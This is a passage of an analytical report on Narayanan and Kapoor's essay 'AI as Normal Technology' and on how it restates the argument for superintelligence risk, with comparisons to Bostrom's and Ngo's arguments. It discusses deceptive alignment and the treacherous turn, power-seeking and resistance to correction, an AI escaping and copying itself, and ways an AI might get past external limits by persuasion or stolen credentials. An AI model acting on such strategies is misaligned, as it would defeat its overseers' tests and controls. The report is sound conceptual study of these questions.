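# How "AI as Normal Technology" restates the argument for superintelligence risk

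## The essay, the argument it answers and the terms used

*AI as Normal Technology* is a long essay on the future of artificial intelligence by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton, where Kapoor was a doctoral candidate (Derek Thompson, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, 2026). They hold what this report calls the normal-technology view, that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and that people and institutions can keep it under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They wrote the essay against what they call the superintelligence view, that AI may become an agent far more capable than any human and escape human control, perhaps causing human extinction.

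"AI as Normal Technology" summarizes the argument for superintelligence risk as one in which capability leads to power, and power leads to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote this summary in order to answer it, so their answer addresses people who believe in the risk only to the extent that the summary resembles what those people have argued.

### The essay and its limits

Narayanan and Kapoor mean three things when they call AI normal technology: a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription for how to treat it. The description could be right for 2025 even if the prediction is wrong for 2035. The prediction also depends on the prescription, because it assumes that firms and regulators will keep working to control AI. If they neglected that work, the prediction could fail even though the prescription was still sound.

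The essay has four parts. Narayanan summarized each as a question with a one-line answer in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference. The first question is how soon AI's transformative effects will come, and his answer is over decades. The second is what human labor will look like in a world with advanced AI. He answers that everything will change and yet mostly stay the same, with more and more work going into specifying tasks for AI systems and overseeing them. The third is about catastrophic risks, and his answer is that there is work to do but society is on track. The fourth is what policymakers should do, and he answers that they should promote the spread of useful AI and improve resilience, which is a society's capacity to take shocks and limit the damage.

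Most of the argument about danger in "AI as Normal Technology" is in the second and third parts. They cover accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment, and slower harms such as inequality and the concentration of power. The essay treats catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative of these risks, and it leaves out military AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor state a worldview and do not claim to defend a proposition. They decline to answer opponents point by point because that would have made the essay several times longer. They describe what they consider the median outcome without assigning probabilities, though they try to offer predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. They look ahead to a world in which AI is far more advanced than it is today, and write that they "do not know" what follows it.

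Someone can accept a median forecast of gradual change and still see a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, so the forecast alone cannot refute the argument for superintelligence risk. To refute it, Narayanan and Kapoor need their separate reasons for thinking that control is achievable.

### What "normal" means

The essay's second sentence counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, but many readers took the title to mean that AI is a minor matter. Five months after the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they had not meant to call AI unremarkable. In an ideal world, they wrote, the title would have been "AI as Technology". They kept "normal" to distance themselves from the idea that AI is an exception to everything known about technology. They ask people to treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose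 technologies, meaning those with uses across the whole economy, and they do not sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones.

Normal does not mean predictable either. A technology's social effects arise from how people interact with it, and the authors think nobody can predict them from the technology alone. Their examples from 2025 are AI companions and "AI psychosis", a harm they link to chatbots' tendency to flatter users. Both surprised most observers, while the widely forecast manipulation of elections by AI had not happened.

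A second misreading is that the essay's thesis depends on slow progress in AI research. Interest in the essay surged in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5 and disappointed many people who had expected a leap. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* rejects this support. The authors expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis. Test scores therefore cannot settle whether the thesis is right. The evidence has to come from how people use AI systems, what those systems do in use, and whether controls hold. The authors accept that highly capable agents would put much greater strain on their claims about outside limits.

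It is somewhat unclear how strong the thesis is meant to be. Its core, according to the guide, is that a long causal chain lies between a gain in capability and an effect on society, that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, and that people can therefore intervene at many points. The authors call this a very weak claim, close to a tautology for anyone who shares this causal picture. But it does not establish their conclusion about safety on its own. They say that the economic case and the safety case overlap little, and that a reader may accept one and doubt the other. The economic case is that better capabilities will not remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety case is that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that doing so does not look especially hard. A manager who has watched a software rollout drag on for three years has good reason to believe the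 economic case, but little evidence from that experience about the safety case.

### Later work

The essay came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, a scenario of imminent superintelligence by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, and the two soon became the standard pair in discussions of where AI is heading. The timing was a coincidence, because the Knight Institute's publication date depended on a symposium. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter from *AI Snake Oil*, the title of their 2024 book, to *AI as Normal Technology*. They also announced a book-length version of the essay, which they planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027.

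Narayanan and Kapoor have extended the framework in follow-up essays, which they list on their site. In February 2026 they applied it to legal services, and in May they asked whether AI risks call for extraordinary government intervention. They applied it to software engineers in June, and in August they reported on two case studies of AI agents attempting open-ended AI research.

In the newest piece, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 10, 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a non-profit research organization called STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They still hold that the pace of transformation will depend more on human and organizational change than on progress in capabilities. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they treat alignment as one of many defenses, of which they consider resilience the most neglected.

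The emphasis on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems in a repeating loop, has grown. In the 2025 guide, the authors said they had barely discussed it because they did not think better technical design could overcome limits outside the system. In the research agenda of Kapoor and colleagues, measuring progress towards it comes first.

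### Four stages from invention to diffusion

The normal-technology view depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, which people lump together as "AI progress". The table follows one case through all four, using the example and measures from Narayanan's slides. The case starts with the large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text, including computer code.

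| Stage | What happens | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop AI methods that improve capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) |
| Innovation | Developers turn the methods into products and applications | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much a product helps its users |
| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use the technology | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys |
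| Diffusion | Use spreads through society, and firms, norms and laws may have to change | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators |

"Extreme personalization" presumably means that people routinely have software made to fit them, which would disrupt the business of selling one program to millions. The slides label the last two stages "early adoption" and "adaptation", which is clearer in one respect, because in the essay adoption is a single decision and diffusion is the spread of such decisions, so the fourth stage consists largely of the third.

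A company deploys a capability when it makes that capability available. With a chatbot, the company can do this for hundreds of millions of people in a day. Diffusion concerns how many of them use it, for how long and for what.

### The argument for superintelligence risk

Newcomers usually meet the argument in roughly this form. Several companies are trying to build AI systems that outdo people at nearly all intellectual work, and they may succeed. Nobody yet knows how to make sure such a system pursues exactly the goals its makers intend. Money, computing power and influence are useful for almost any goal, and so is staying switched on. A system with the wrong goals would therefore have reason to gather resources and resist correction. If it were also much better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering, people could not stop it, and humanity might lose control of its future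 or die out.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, set out a version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the case to a wider public in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* traces the alarm of September 2026 to Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, another researcher there, backed him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 10 percent. The article is hostile to the whole argument, but its complaint that journalists had hardly examined where such claims come from is fair. The reasoning is in the published work of the proponents, not in a resignation or a probability estimate. Proponents here are writers who argue that advanced AI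 poses a serious risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

### Capability, power and control

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition covers only performance, not consciousness, goals or what the system has access to. Narayanan and Kapoor think the concept is incoherent as people usually conceive it, and they replace it with two others.

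Capability is what an AI system can do when someone gives it a task. Power, as Narayanan and Kapoor define it, is the ability to modify one's environment. For example, drafting a faultless payment order is a capability. If a bank also lets the system send the order, for any amount and without a second signature, the system has power. The bank can withdraw that permission without changing the capability. Institutional control means limits of this kind, which deployers, regulators, auditors, courts and security staff set from outside a system.

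Proponents worry that a sufficiently capable system could obtain such permissions for itself by persuasion, deceit or breaking in. They use the term "power-seeking" to mean pursuing resources, access or influence as a means to some further goal.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system act as its developer or user intends. Narayanan and Kapoor separate misalignment from misuse, where a user means harm, and from accidents, where the system fails to work as designed. A misaligned system works as designed, but the design or the command failed to capture what people wanted. The standard illustration is the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which takes over the world's resources to do it. A chatbot that insults a customer may also be misaligned, so the term covers minor harms as well as catastrophic ones.

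Loss of control, which both sides want to avoid, means that people can no longer stop, correct or restrain AI systems whose actions seriously affect them. It differs from misalignment because a misaligned system that its operators can switch off is defective but still under their control.

### Writing an argument as a premise chain

Philosophers often test an argument by rewriting it as a premise chain, a numbered list of claims (the premises) that together yield the conclusion. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise or find a gap between the steps. But the person who writes the list has a lot of freedom, and their choices affect where the argument looks weak.

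Suppose that residents fear a new chemical plant will poison their wells. One could write their argument like this:

1. The plant will store large amounts of solvent.
2. Some of the solvent will escape.
3. Escaped solvent will reach the wells.

Or like this:

1. The plant will store large amounts of solvent.
2. The owner will save money on tanks.
3. From cheap tanks, solvent will reach the wells.

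A critic of the first list will look for evidence about leaks and soil. The obvious reply to the second list is that inspectors can force the owner to buy good tanks. Even if that is correct, the residents may still be in danger, because good tanks may leak too. If the residents argued only from the first list, a critic who gives this reply has refuted an argument they didn't make.

The number of premises also affects the total. If a reader gives each premise a probability of 80 percent, assuming the earlier ones hold, two premises together get 64 percent and six get 26 percent. Splitting a claim into smaller steps should not change the total, because each step should be more probable than the whole claim, but a reader who gives every step 80 percent will get a lower total when there are more steps. A chain of premises also covers only one route to its conclusion. Even if solvent is unlikely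 to reach the wells through the soil, the wells may be unsafe if a flood could carry it there.

Narayanan and Kapoor restate the risk argument as a very short chain of premises in order to answer it. Critics can restate an opponent's case well, sometimes more clearly than the opponent did. Readers can check this restatement by comparing its premises with those that proponents published, and by seeing whether the proponents' arguments need the premise that the two critics dispute.

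## How the essay restates the risk argument

Narayanan and Kapoor restate the argument for superintelligence risk in two short paragraphs and a diagram, in a part of their essay that is mostly about the future of human work. They lead up to it by criticizing a common picture that ranks species on a single scale of intelligence, with a great deal of room above humans for AI. They object that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species, let alone to rank them on one scale. Their larger objection is that power, rather than intelligence, is what matters for AI's effects, and that people have gained power through technology while their bodies and brains have hardly changed. In that sense, they write, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their pre-technological ancestors, since they can alter the planet and its climate.

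### The argument as numbered premises

"AI as Normal Technology" restates the worry without the words "intelligence" and "superintelligence". The worry is that if AI capabilities keep increasing indefinitely, AI systems may gain more and more power, and people will then lose control. In the diagram, one arrow leads from capability to power and another from power to loss of control.

The essay has no numbered list. The numbering here, and some of the wording, is this report's own reading of the text:

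1. AI capabilities will keep increasing indefinitely.
2. If they do, some AI systems may gain enough power to pose catastrophic risks.
3. If AI systems have that much power, people will lose control of them.

It follows that people may lose control of AI unless someone breaks the chain. The threshold in the second premise comes from the paragraph after the restatement, where Narayanan and Kapoor describe what the first arrow would have to produce. The premise needs a threshold because they count even a small ability to modify the environment as power. A program that trades shares already has that ability, and this alone does not put humanity at risk.

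The authors accept the first premise, that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. They dispute the second, because they think people can keep capable systems from acquiring immense power. They do not dispute the third, and never argue that an immensely powerful AI system would be harmless or that people could still restrain it. They want to prevent any system from becoming that powerful.

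"AI as Normal Technology" also says it is irrelevant whether the capabilities are humanlike or superhuman. In its version of the argument, a mediocre system that runs a power grid without supervision is more worrying than a brilliant one that can only answer exam questions. A critic therefore can't refute the argument by claiming that AI will never think like a person.

The third premise needs an assumption about what an AI system is trying to do, since a system with enormous power that did exactly what its operators wanted would still be under their control. None of the three premises states this assumption, but Narayanan and Kapoor supply it indirectly. They describe alignment techniques as attempts to stop powerful AI systems from acting against human interests, so the second arrow presumably stands for the danger that such systems will act this way.

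### Two places to intervene

Anyone who accepts the first premise has two ways to prevent a loss of control, one at each arrow. The bank from the previous section could refuse to let its AI system send payment orders, which would limit the system's power. Or it could let the system send any order and rely on the system's developer to have trained it to send only honest ones.

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, proponents of the superintelligence view are pessimistic about the first method and so focus on the second. Narayanan and Kapoor call their own view "precisely the opposite".

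| Arrow | How to break it | Superintelligence view, as they describe it | Normal-technology view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to power | Keep capable systems from getting dangerous power | Pessimistic that anyone can do this | Optimistic, and the main line of defense |
| Power to loss of control | Make powerful systems act in people's interests | The main line of defense, through alignment | Alignment has a limited role, and safety should not depend on it |

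In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the outside commentator dkalish takes the diagram to mean that people who hold the superintelligence view treat more capable models as nearly the same as more powerful ones, or think that capability leads inevitably to power. *AI as Normal Technology* attributes a weaker view to them, which is that people probably can't prevent capable models from becoming powerful. This view is harder to refute, because someone could think that nearly all capable systems will stay within their limits and still doubt that people can keep every one of them there.

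"Precisely the opposite" also makes the essay sound more hostile to alignment than it is. "AI as Normal Technology" credits alignment with reducing harmful and biased outputs and with making language models fit to sell. Most of its case against relying on alignment concerns misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or phishing, because the criminal plan exists only in the attacker's code. This is a good reason to doubt that developers can build a model that refuses every bad user. It has much less bearing on whether they can build a model that does not itself work against its developers, which is the question at the second arrow.

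### Two readings of the restatement

It is somewhat unclear whether the proponents' argument still holds once the essay restates it in terms of capability and power. The argument may need a coherent concept of superintelligence and fail because there isn't one. Or the concept may only have been a confusing way to state a real worry, which still needs an answer when put in the new terms.

Several passages support the first reading. In their introduction, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligent AI "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They complain that much of the founding literature on the risk uses "intelligence" imprecisely. They say their reasons for playing the word down are not just rhetorical, because they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI's help. In their closing remarks, they reject assumptions that the concept of superintelligence needs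 to be meaningful. In a podcast debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*, Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025), Narayanan said that he and Kapoor "dispute the whole premise of superintelligence".

The restatement supports the second reading. If the argument had collapsed along with the concept of superintelligence, "AI as Normal Technology" would not need to list the options for preventing a loss of control, or to spend much of two parts defending one of them. The essay also keeps using the word, as in "superintelligence in the sense of power". Its part on policy warns that some measures it favors might make it harder to control a potentially superintelligent AI, a warning that would be unnecessary if the concept were incoherent.

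Narayanan's debate with Kokotajlo is a small test of the two readings. Kokotajlo defined a superintelligence as an AI agent that is better than the best humans at every important cognitive task, even if only slightly. An AI could meet this definition even if performance at some tasks has a ceiling just above the human level, as Narayanan had suggested is true of writing. According to the Bankless transcript, Narayanan questioned the consequences rather than saying the definition made no sense. He asked why systems that were only a little better than people would produce a dramatic acceleration.

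The second reading fits more of the essay, and the rest of the argument makes little sense without it, but the first still matters. Narayanan and Kapoor write that control becomes "much more tractable" if AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI, especially if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. So whether AI is superhuman, a question they had called irrelevant, becomes relevant again. The answer doesn't change the wording of the chain, but it may greatly affect whether people can break the first arrow, because an AI that can persuade the people guarding it is harder to control.

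Five months later, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* described superintelligence as "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined", and listed this among the few basic premises behind both the economic and the safety arguments. If superintelligence is impossible under some definitions, those definitions must make sense, and the claim that it is impossible needs evidence about what AI can become. Outside readers have also had trouble with this position. In a single post, dkalish reports both that the authors reject the framework of superintelligence and that they do not necessarily reject future superintelligent models, only their arrival within a few years.

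### Where the claim about speed comes from

The diagram gives no timescale for either arrow. The second premise would be equally true whether AI systems took a week or a century to gain dangerous power. The claim that AI will transform society over decades comes from the essay's first part, on the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue there that developers learn what a product needs only when people use it, that organizations change slowly, and that each round of learning and change takes time.

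Slow adoption matters to the argument about danger because it gives regulators time. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that safety regulation might be harder if adoption were so rapid that regulators stepped in too late, but say they have seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks. Slow diffusion therefore makes it easier for people to break the first arrow, but they still have to act. Firms could hand more and more authority to AI systems over forty years, with every step looking reasonable at the time, and the result could be the same.

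*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, separates the two arguments more sharply. It replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted the argument about the labor market but rejected the one about risks. It argues that the labor argument rests on the speed of diffusion, while the argument about misuse rests on society's ability to build resilience and on the balance between offense and defense, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. An attacker, it notes, can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt the technology, which is a slow process.

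The authors were writing about human attackers, but an AI system that broke into a network, or copied itself to computers where nobody had installed it, would also bypass adoption. They don't draw this conclusion, and their new argument is only about misuse, so it doesn't change the restatement.

### The paperclip maximizer and deceptive alignment

In the third part of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor take up misalignment and discuss for the first time what an AI system might be trying to do. They begin with the paperclip maximizer, which they describe as an AI that takes its goal literally and gathers power and influence because these would help it make more paperclips.

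Narayanan and Kapoor treat the argument as a story about a machine that misinterprets its orders, and they think it depends on "dubious assumptions" about how people deploy technology. They argue that a system has to do well at less important tasks before an organization gives it authority over anything important, and that a system without common sense would fail at those tasks. They imagine a robot sent to the store to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If the robot took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. Its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, so it would never gain control of a factory, let alone the world economy.

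This persuasively answers the fear that an AI will take its instructions too literally. But the thought experiment also contains the idea that power is useful for reaching the goal, which the robot does not illustrate. A system could fully understand what people want from it and still have a somewhat different goal. It could obey traffic laws, pay for the paperclips and pass every early test, because passing would get it more authority.

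The story is also hard to reconcile with the diagram. In the diagram, alignment enters at the second arrow, as a way to stop a system that already has power from misusing it. In the story, the system seeks power because it already has a bad goal. If that is right, misalignment affects both arrows, and people who want to keep power away from capable systems have to deal with systems that are trying to get it.

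Narayanan and Kapoor then discuss deceptive alignment, which they call a more sophisticated version of the concern. A deceptively aligned system appears aligned during evaluation or early deployment but behaves harmfully once it has enough power. They acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deceptive behavior in leading AI models. In the superintelligence view, as they describe it, such a system is a "ticking time bomb" because a superintelligence could easily defeat any human attempt to check whether it was aligned, and would wait until it had enough power to cause harm.

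"AI as Normal Technology" treats deception as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, for developers to work on before release and throughout deployment. Developers already look for it when they evaluate powerful models. Advances in AI improve the detection of deception as well as deception itself. Defenders can also inspect the system's internals, although the essay acknowledges that how much this helps depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in understanding it. A deceptive system that goes undetected would still face other defenses, such as hardened infrastructure and financial controls.

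The version of the time-bomb argument in "AI as Normal Technology" relies on the system being superintelligent, and the first reading of the restatement matters here. Nobody has shown that a system short of superintelligence would easily defeat every test, but deception can matter even if it only works sometimes. The paper's answer to the paperclip maximizer depends on early tests revealing bad systems. If a system can sometimes tell when it is being tested, passing is weaker evidence that it is safe, and an organization that relies on the result may give the system more authority too soon. How much weaker is an empirical question, and calling deception an engineering problem does not answer it.

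Narayanan and Kapoor add that some designs are more prone to misalignment than others. They single out the use of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, to pursue a single objective over a long period. In one well-known example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle one area, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents built this way to be more useless than dangerous in the open-ended real world. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative because further research might show that the true risk is zero.

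"AI as Normal Technology" gives less attention than it promises to the case of an escaped AI agent. Its discussion of accidents considers a relatively obscure company losing control of an agent that "escapes", copies itself and causes a catastrophe. The paper classifies this as misalignment and defers it to the discussion of that topic. That discussion never returns to the escaped agent by name, so the general appeal to downstream defenses has to cover it. This gap matters because an escaped agent would have gained power that no deployer had chosen to give it.

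### Limits outside the system

In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restated the essay's thesis as a long causal chain and added a claim that the original diagram lacks. The guide says that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI system cannot overcome them just by improving its own technical design. It says this would hold even if AI systems learned to improve themselves.

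This is a reason to doubt the second premise, because people decide how much power an AI system has, however capable it becomes. A system that rewrites its own code may become better at drafting payment orders, but the bank still requires a second signature.

The words in parentheses join two different claims. Some external limits come from the way the world works. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) pointed out that developers of medical treatments need clinical trials, which often involve thousands of people and last 10 to 15 years. Other limits exist only as long as someone enforces them, such as the second signature, which a bank could quickly abolish if it found it slow and expensive. The word "are" describes today's institutions, and "should be" adds a recommendation that people keep the limits external, perhaps against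 commercial pressure.

The guide also rules out only one way for a system to get past a limit, which is by redesigning itself. A system could instead persuade the second signatory or steal the credentials without changing its own design. Whether it could succeed depends on how capable it is compared with the people and software guarding the limit, which is again the comparison the authors had set aside.

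### Resilience over nonproliferation

The choice of arrow affects policy. If people can't stop capable AI from gaining power, it makes sense to keep capable AI in very few hands, where governments can watch it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach nonproliferation. It includes export controls on hardware, licenses to build or distribute powerful AI, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They grant that nonproliferation looks appealing, and possibly necessary, to someone who expects a superintelligence.

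"AI as Normal Technology" rejects nonproliferation for two main reasons. It would be very hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of building them keeps falling. It would also leave society fragile. If many applications depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If someone leaks a closely held model, a society that had relied on secrecy would have few other defenses. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan added that many defenses against superintelligence concentrate corporate and government power, and that nonproliferation makes shocks more sudden.

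Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to invest in resilience. They sort resilience measures into four groups and expect the first three to help whatever AI turns out to be. Those three include protecting the free press and whistleblowers, building technical expertise in government, and setting up early warning systems. The fourth includes open model releases and wide access to AI for defense. They acknowledge that these measures would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend pursuing them cautiously for now and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open model after thousands of people have copied it, so changing course would come too late for models already released.

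In the 2026 reply to Thompson, the authors wrote that nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas AI has no such physical bottleneck. They estimated that restricting access to AI could gain a few months at most. But in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they acknowledge that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access might help in the short run. Schools, hospitals and power grids would need the time most, since many of them are poorly defended today.

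Narayanan and Kapoor object to nonproliferation partly because it can give AI systems more power. This objection depends on a broad sense of the word, which includes a mindset of centralizing control as much as possible, with governments and model developers, and distrusting deployers and users. A developer with this mindset wants the model to decide which requests are safe. To do this well, the model needs information about who is asking and why, so the developer gives it access to more data, perhaps including the user's search history. The developer may also run large organizations of AI agents in-house, where outsiders cannot interfere with them, and keep them separate from ordinary human organizations. Each of these steps gives AI systems more autonomy, more resources or more ability to organize. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such measures could "enable superintelligence in the sense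 of power" and so increase the risk they were supposed to reduce.

The mechanism is plausible and follows directly from the chain, because trying to make the model trustworthy at the second arrow strengthens the first. But it applies to only some of the measures that "AI as Normal Technology" calls nonproliferation. For example, letting a model read its users' search histories gives it more access, but an export ban on chips gives no AI system any new access, and removing dangerous knowledge from a model reduces its capability without changing its power.

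## Risk arguments that run through a superintelligence

The restatement represents the whole step from capability to power with one arrow. Proponents who expect a superintelligence have written a great deal about this step, and they disagree about how AI would gain power. Bostrom thinks an AI could outthink everyone else and take power, while Kokotajlo and his co-authors, in *AI 2027*, describe officials handing it over. They also disagree about whether the danger depends on AI improving very fast, and about how much they need to show about an AI's goals.

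### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gave the argument its best-known form. About a third of the way through the book he draws together three points from earlier chapters and adds a remark about people. As numbered premises, they are:

1. The first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage and so be able to shape the future of life from Earth.
2. Its final goals could easily be ones that no human has.
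3. With almost any such goal, it would probably have reason to acquire resources without limit and to remove threats.
4. People are a possible threat, consist of useful matter, and depend on resources that the AI could use for something else.

Bostrom concludes that human extinction is a plausible default outcome, meaning that it may happen if nobody takes effective precautions. He admits to "loose ends" and does not claim certainty.

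The second premise comes from the orthogonality thesis in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. For example, a machine could be brilliant at mathematics, engineering and persuasion and use all of those skills to calculate more decimals of pi. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that lacks the memory for complicated goals. He also thinks the thesis could hold even if some moral truths motivate anyone who fully understands them, because a machine might plan superbly without that understanding.

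But orthogonality only concerns what is possible. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply anyone could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choice. To argue that a superintelligence is likely to lack human values, he adds that a goal like calculating pi is probably easier to build in than human values are. This assumption was more natural when people imagined programmers writing the goal down. Developers now train systems on enormous amounts of human writing, and it is not obvious how that could produce a generally intelligent machine that cared only about pi. Later proponents of the argument have mostly replaced this step with claims about training.

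The third premise is the instrumental convergence thesis, that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. Suppose that an agent wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely sure that it counted correctly, so it keeps checking. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if acquiring extra resources has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it will keep acquiring them to continue checking. Bostrom also lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent and developing better technology as intermediate goals of this kind.

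Bostrom argues only that an agent without serious rivals would seek unlimited resources. An agent that faces equals, or can't easily turn raw materials into something useful, may not find further resources worth the effort of acquiring them. Bostrom also grants that a weak agent's goals matter little because people can easily control it. The third premise therefore depends on the first, and most of the argument depends on how an AI would get its advantage.

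### How intellect becomes power

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. He gives two main reasons to think the first superintelligence might have one.

One reason is speed. Bostrom quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Bostrom writes the rate of improvement as a fraction:

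rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply the effort at first. Once the system supplies most of it, the effort grows with the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out and growth is only linear, so self-improvement alone does not guarantee an intelligence explosion.

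Bostrom calls the rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence the takeoff. It could take from minutes to centuries. If it takes days, months or a few years, he thinks one project will probably get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. His argument therefore depends on how fast the takeoff is, but not on when it happens. After a slow takeoff, several superintelligences might hold each other in check, which could still be dangerous for people, but in a different way.

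His other reason is a list of six skills that he calls superpowers.

| Skill | What it could give an AI |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Greater intelligence, and through it the other skills |
| Strategizing | Ways to reach distant goals and defeat intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Human helpers, release from confinement, influence over states |
| Hacking | Stolen money and computing power, escape, control of infrastructure |
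| Technology research | Weapons and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Wealth with which to buy services, hardware and influence |

Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would not need a body. Its power, he writes, "resides in its brain, not its hands", and one pliable human accomplice would probably be enough. In an example he takes from Yudkowsky, an AI designs proteins, emails the matching DNA sequences to a laboratory that synthesizes DNA to order, and pays or tricks someone to get them to mix the vials that arrive. The mixture forms a primitive molecular-scale machine, which the AI uses to build better ones. Finding a gullible person takes no superhuman skill, but nobody has shown that such a machine is possible.

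The superpowers are defined relative to what others can do. A system has the hacking superpower only if it is far better than the security experts who oppose it, and the technology research superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. An AI that met such a standard would obviously be powerful, so the list gives little evidence that any AI will meet it. If defenders' tools improve at the same pace, the threshold rises too. Bostrom's argument therefore needs one project to pull ahead quickly.

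Bostrom also draws on human history. Minor changes in our ancestors' brains led to language, accumulated culture and eventually control of the planet, so a much larger gain in intelligence might bring much more power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on the book, objects that brains had grown far more before humans appeared, without any such effect. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might be smart compared with a person in the way that a person is smart compared with a beetle or a worm. Davis asks what would follow if the superintelligence and the person were more like an elephant and a mouse. A participant in the reading group added that humans may owe their power to better ways of storing and sharing knowledge rather than to general intelligence. These objections weaken the inference from greater intelligence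 to greater power, but the last offers little reassurance, since AI systems may also be very good at storing and sharing knowledge.

An AI with a decisive advantage might not use it, just as the United States did not try to conquer the world while it alone had nuclear weapons. Bostrom replies that conquest would have required appalling sacrifices then, but would require few with a large enough technological lead. Human conspirators also have to fear one another, whereas a single AI does not. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI's goals might make such bets attractive.

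However, an AI could cause a catastrophe without dominating the world. It could wreck civilization and destroy itself in the process without ever having a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Someone who doubts that any AI could rule the world therefore has a reason to reject Bostrom's first premise, but not to conclude that AI is safe.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom argues that watching an AI in a closed test environment may not reveal a bad goal before the AI becomes powerful. He reasons that good behavior serves a weak AI well whatever its goals are, because people will shut down a system that misbehaves and release one that cooperates. He calls the later change in behavior the treacherous turn. Its usual form is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well until it has enough power to do harm.

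Bostrom imagines decades in which self-driving cars and military drones cause fewer accidents as they become smarter. Engineers conclude from the data that smarter AI is safer. They then test a much more capable system and release it after it passes. The data were accurate, but they came from systems too weak to gain anything by deceiving their makers.

An AI can make a treacherous turn without having deceived anyone early on. Suppose its goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it can do so only by being helpful and earning money, and it does both in good faith. Later it works out that it could put electrodes into the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain. Inspectors who looked for deception in the early years would have found none, because the AI had not yet thought of this plan. "AI as Normal Technology" replies that developers can treat deception as an engineering problem, but better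 lie detection would not help until the AI had thought of the electrodes. This does not refute the reply, because inspectors could keep looking after release, and if the AI hid its new idea, there would be deception to detect.

### Ngo's second species argument

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, was dissatisfied with the existing arguments. He found the early work less relevant to modern machine learning, in which developers train systems instead of programming their behavior, and the later work scattered and brief. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, rebuilt the case around what he calls the second species argument. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. His claim is that, unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that:

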